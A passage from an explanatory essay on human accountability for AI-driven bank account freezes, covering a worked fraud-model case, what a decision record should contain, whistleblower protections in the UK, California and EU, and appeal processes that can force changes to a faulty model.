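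The regulators do want staff to escalate some matters. Since April, a senior manager may break the conduct rules if she doesn't take reasonable steps to make sure her staff report internally anything the firm must tell the FCA, according to Mondaq's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026).

Part of the objection still holds, because personal liability could make a manager freeze more accounts. He can easily imagine getting in trouble for letting a fraud through, but much less easily for keeping an honest company waiting. A bank can counter this by judging managers on delays in releasing accounts as well as on missed frauds.

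### What the record should contain

A good record lets an outsider see what each decision rested on. This one covers the panel's decision on Tuesday:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI output and version | Fraud model 4.2: 83% probability of fraud. Main factors: first payment from this payer, director changed two weeks earlier |
| Evidence seen | Model's score, six months of payments. Purchase order received on Friday but not in the panel's file |
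| Dissent | Analyst: "Payer looks genuine. Suggest we ring the council." |
| Decision | Keep the account frozen |
| Named decider | Martin Keane, panel chair |
| Reasons | High score, recent change of director |
| Time | Referred Friday 6 March, 11:05. Decided Tuesday 10 March, 14:20, after four minutes' discussion |
| Later outcome | Council confirmed the payment on Monday 16 March. Account released at 15:10. Wages ten days late |

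When staff make a decision, they should complete every field except the outcome, and nobody should be able to edit those entries afterwards. Otherwise people may improve the stated reasons once they know how the case ended. Someone outside the panel should fill in the outcome. The manager's choice on Friday to wait for the panel was a decision too, so it needs its own record.

An auditor would mostly analyze these records together rather than one at a time. Suppose she checks the outcomes of 400 escalated freezes and finds that 60 were wrong. Of the 40 freezes where staff recorded dissent, 24 (60%) were wrong, compared with 36 (10%) of the other 360. The bank could then require a phone call to the payer whenever an analyst objects. In this sample, that would have meant 40 calls, which might have caught 24 of the 60 mistakes. She can also check whether wrong freezes became more common after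 the bank installed version 4.2, and which deciders leave the reasons blank.

The owner needs only part of one record. If he can see which evidence the panel considered, he will notice that the purchase order is missing and can send it again. The recorded times help him claim for late wages or a missed van payment. The bank can withhold the exact score, and it can give him job titles instead of names so that an angry customer doesn't go looking for the analyst. If the bank has reported a suspicion of money laundering, it may have to withhold more. A regulator or ombudsman should be able to see the whole record unless the law forbids it.

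### Going around a blocked manager

If the analyst sees the same mistake every week and her manager tells her to stop writing notes about it, she needs a way to reach internal audit or a director without his permission. Audit can pull the records, test her claim and report to the board's audit committee. Large British banks must make a non-executive director responsible for overseeing how the bank treats whistleblowers.

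Sometimes senior leaders themselves obstruct escalation. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior colleague he had hired. The FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 for this in 2018. He kept his job at the time, which may have discouraged others from raising concerns.

When internal routes fail, the analyst may have to report outside the institution, and the law protects her only in some circumstances. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any industry who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law, whether they tell the government or a manager who can investigate. SB 53 adds protection for employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety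 from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update anyone who uses it every month and brief directors every quarter.

SB 53 sets a high bar for "catastrophic," requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an investigator thought her company should warn the police about one violent user, her concern would probably not meet that bar. The general law might not protect her either if no law required the company to give that warning.

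The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants. Employers with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to the authorities. They can go public in an emergency, or if the authorities don't act in time. An employer that punishes someone after a protected report must prove it had another reason. The directive already covered financial services, consumer protection and personal data, and since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act.

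These laws mostly protect people who report illegality or serious danger, and many harmful AI decisions involve neither. If the bank's model is lawful but often wrong, the analyst may have no legal protection for reporting it outside the bank. The bank's policy should therefore protect staff who report a harmful system in good faith, even if the system is lawful.

### Appeals that can change the system

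The roofing company has the strongest reason to challenge the freeze, but British data protection law gives the right to contest an automated decision only to individuals, including sole traders, and not to limited companies. A company this small can probably complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if the company accepts it. But the bank first gets between 15 business days and eight weeks to reply, depending on the complaint, and employees can't wait that long for their wages.

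The bank therefore needs its own urgent appeal process. When a freeze blocks wages or rent, someone who took no part in the decision should answer the appeal within one working day. That person should accept new evidence and be able to release the money. If they can only recommend that the panel reconsider, the owner has to wait until Tuesday again.

Customers seem to care about accountability. In research for the FCA's Mills Review, 67% of respondents worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong with AI in financial services, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026).

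Reversing individual decisions isn't enough, as Robodebt showed when tribunals cancelled debts one at a time. Suppose the model wrongly freezes 200 companies a month because they have a new director and a new payer. Ten appeal and all of them win. The appeal body has decided every case correctly but helped only 5% of the affected companies, and the model will freeze another 200 next month.

The appeal reviewer doesn't have the expertise to rebuild a fraud model, but after a few similar reversals, she should be able to require the model's owner to investigate and reply in writing by a fixed date. If the owner doesn't reply in time, the model should stop freezing accounts on the grounds she overturned until he does. The bank should also recheck the other 190 companies without waiting for them to complain, since it already knows which accounts it froze.
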